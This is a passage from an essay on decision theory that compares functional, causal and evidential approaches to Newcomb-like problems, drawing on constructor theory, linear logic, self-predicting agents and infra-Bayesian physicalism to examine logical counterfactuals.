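If somebody reprograms both Emmy and her twin to cooperate, Emmy gets $1,000,000. If somebody reprograms only Emmy, the twin still defects and she gets nothing. A functional decision theorist evaluates cooperation by the result of changing both, and a causal decision theorist by the result of changing only Emmy. Constructor theory allows both changes and gives no reason to prefer either, so it doesn't settle the central disagreement in decision theory.

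The determinism requirement also does not apply when the twins are only nearly alike, even if the twin's state differs from s only by one remembered phone number that has nothing to do with the decision. One could describe both twins as performing the same task, but somebody would first have to identify that task. Functional decision theory has a similar problem. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of the theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, as well as an account of logical counterfactuals. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that solving only the problem of logical counterfactuals would yield a "Self-FDT", an agent that reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

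### Abstract causes and impossible suppositions

Deutsch's abstract constructors seem to give functional decision theory a better foundation. If the information on the Athenians' scroll can maintain the ship of Theseus, perhaps Emmy's decision function can cause both her action and the predictor's forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether such a function is an object in its own right and use the idea only to simplify their explanations.

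The foundation supports the supposition "if all these machines had contained different code", which is possible, but not the one the theory needs, "if this code had a different output". The scroll carries information only because someone could have drawn a different ship on it, and Emmy's source code is information in the same sense. But nobody can change the code's output on a given input without changing the code. Similarly, no device can permute the possible values of 6288 + 1048, so the value of the sum is not an information variable, although the digits on a display are.

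Deutsch's view of proof might seem to weaken the connection between mathematics and necessity. He holds that computation and proof are physical processes, so different laws of physics would make different functions computable and different statements provable. He uses the term "mathematicians' misconception" for the belief that logic alone determines what counts as a proof. If physics allowed a system whose motion revealed whether a statement was true, observing it could prove statements that no ordinary computer can prove.

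But Deutsch adds that different laws wouldn't change which mathematical statements are *true*. In another universe, Emmy might be able to prove more about her own code, or less. She might even have the halting oracle that the proof-based agents need. Her function would still have the same output. Deutsch's claim therefore bears on what an embedded agent can know about itself, and whether an agent meets a spurious proof may depend on physics. But the claim doesn't give the agent a way to suppose that its function has a different output.

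Physicists reason usefully from suppositions that their theories forbid, as in Deutsch's example of magnetic monopoles. He adds that transforming one impossible state into another may even be a possible task. This resembles functional decision theory's problem, except that a physicist can drop the law that forbids monopoles and still have consistent equations for the rest of electromagnetism. The rest of mathematics entails that Emmy's function outputs "only B", so to suppose otherwise she would have to give up some rule of arithmetic or some step in running her code, and physics provides no basis for choosing which.

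The nearest consistent substitute for supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is to suppose that every calculator has the same fault and gives that answer. This is easy to imagine, and physicists could work out its consequences. But it again amounts to reprogramming all the copies, which requires someone to list them.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues avoid impossible suppositions because their agents treat their own actions as evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents. Suppose Emmy thinks another player's choice will match hers with probability r. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, she cooperates if r is above 0.5005. She does not need to read the other player's code or be an exact copy of that player. Two agents may be similar because someone trained both from the same model, or because they arrived at the same solution independently.

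Beliefs like this need not be an extra assumption. These agents give a universe a higher prior probability if a shorter program can describe it. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents, because one description serves for both copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. This partly answers the problem of near-copies, because similarity can be measured by how far two programs can be compressed together.

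When such agents predict each other, their predictions may never settle. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies that the other might follow. Each works out its best policy, which may be missing from the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs, which may change that player's best policy to one missing from the first player's list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that can consistently reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Their agents converge on what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about the world, including how its own behaviour correlates with everyone else's.

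The drawback is that evidential agents can mistake a symptom for a consequence, as in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an evidential agent that is certain it will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking one, and so takes both. An agent that predicts itself doesn't have to be evidential, though. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions, and notes that one way of defining the value of an action would make it a kind of one-step causal decision theorist instead. So being part of the world does not settle which counterfactuals an agent should use, because its designer still has to choose how to define the value of an action.

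### Premises that run out

Taylor's model of the five-and-ten problem uses linear logic, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains, treats formulas as resources. In ordinary logic, one can use a premise as often as one likes. In linear logic, using a premise generally consumes it, much as a vending machine consumes a dollar when it delivers a candy bar. With ⊗ for "together with", Taylor gives the agent two rules:

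- TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ "I took five".
- TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ "I took ten".

Two more rules link the agent to its source code, M. From "I took five" it can infer that M returns "five", and from "I took ten" that M returns "ten". Unlike the other premises, these records can be reused. A derivation then takes three lines:

1. Start.
2. Apply TakeTen. This uses up Start and yields End, $10 and "I took ten".
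3. From "I took ten", infer that M returns "ten".

On line 2 the agent could have applied TakeFive, but not both rules, because there is only one Start. The logic therefore contains no fact about what would have happened on the other path. The alternatives lie in the freedom to construct one proof or another. Taylor concludes that counterfactuals belong to the agent's map of the world, not the world itself.

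"Start → End ⊗ $10" closely resembles a task that lists its resources, but a possible task stays possible however often something performs it, while Start stands for a single occasion. Linear logic can therefore express that Emmy gets to choose only once, which tasks leave out.

The model handles self-knowledge by preventing the agent from using the fact that M is its code until it has acted. Suppose Emmy learned beforehand that M returns "five". By taking the $10, she could derive that M also returns "ten", and from that contradiction that she gets $1,000,000. An agent that maximises the sum it can guarantee would therefore take the $10, so it can never have a correct proof that M returns "five" before it acts. Taylor acknowledges that this is essentially "playing chicken" again. The model also fails if M has to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run M and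 learn its output before acting.

One commenter objected that linear logic works against correlations between copies. If an agent may use "my program outputs one-box" only once, it cannot apply it to both the predictor and its own action. Taylor's model avoids this problem only because it exempts facts about M from the single-use rule. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* raises a different objection, that the five-and-ten problem is a quite specific bug, so it is not especially hard to invent a formalism without it. This is right about the bug, but Taylor's model also represents irreversible choices, which ordinary proof search does not.

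### Which computations the universe runs

Applying functional decision theory requires knowing where in the physical world the agent's function is being computed. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposes a formal way to determine this. Its agents have beliefs about combinations of mathematical and physical facts, and a procedure called the bridge transform derives from these beliefs which computations the universe is running.

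*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a 2025 revision of the theory, illustrates the idea with multiplication. Γ is a finite set of "computational universes", each of which assigns a result to every computation of interest. Most of them assign some wrong results. A physical history is compatible with only some of these universes. If every compatible universe assigns 63 to 7 × 9, then something in the history has computed 7 × 9. If one compatible universe assigns 16 and another assigns 42, then nothing in the history depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 in a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

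For the twins, Γ could have two members, one in which their shared program outputs "cooperate" and one in which it outputs "defect". An agent that knows both players run the program pairs the first with a history in which both cooperate and the second with a history in which both defect. It then chooses as functional decision theory recommends. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent considers a set of probability distributions (or similar measures whose total may be below 1) and guards against the worst one.

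The original theory had an awkward feature called monotonicity. Its bridge transform always allowed that the universe might be running every computation, so the agent could never conclude that a program was not running. As a result, a selfish agent with several copies could care only about the copy that did best. The 2025 revision replaces the transform with a more conservative one, which lets the agent conclude that some programs are not running.

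One drawback of the conservative transform is that narrowing an agent's beliefs can, counterintuitively, add possibilities to what the agent infers from them. In the paper's example, an agent that starts by allowing every combination of mathematical and physical facts ends up confident that the two are unconnected. The theory still lacks an account of how such agents learn.

Γ deliberately includes false mathematics, which lets the theory represent an impossible supposition. A wrong result for Emmy's program is one member of a finite set, so no contradiction follows from it. But the set doesn't determine which physical history goes with which member. The agent's prior beliefs have to determine that, much as Yudkowsky and Soares need someone to supply the graph.

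A forum post, *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, looks for a notion of counterfactual that does not rely on false mathematics. It starts from an ambiguity in the word "I" in the question "what would happen if I took action a?" In reply to a critic, its author concedes that the post does not solve the problem of identifying which structures in the world implement a given function, and adds that functional decision theory has the same problem. For example, if somebody built Emmy's decision procedure inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules that can run any program, she would have to recognise it there.

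### Logical counterfactuals on the five tests

*Options.* Functional decision theory, like causal models, starts from a given list of actions. It has no rule against considering what would happen if the program that always outputs "Low" output "High".

Given a suitable graph, each output leads to a definite outcome or set of odds. There is no general method for drawing such a graph, and without one, a false supposition leads to every outcome or to none in particular.

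Yudkowsky and Soares's agent can be almost certain that it will take one box and still assign taking two an expected value of $11,000, because it intervenes on the output of its decision function instead of conditioning on it. The proof-based and probabilistic versions handle this self-knowledge less well because they depend on the agent not yet having worked out its own action.

The theory was designed for copies and predictors, and it gives a clear answer for exact copies and for a predictor that models the agent accurately. For agents that are only similar, the evidential approach of Meulemans and colleagues is more useful. Constructor theory supports the correlation between exact copies, but it does not support varying them together.

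Once someone has drawn the graph for Newcomb's problem, solving it takes two lines of arithmetic. If nobody gives her the graph, Emmy would have to find every place in the world where something computes her function or a similar one. Nobody has shown how a small agent in a large universe could do that.
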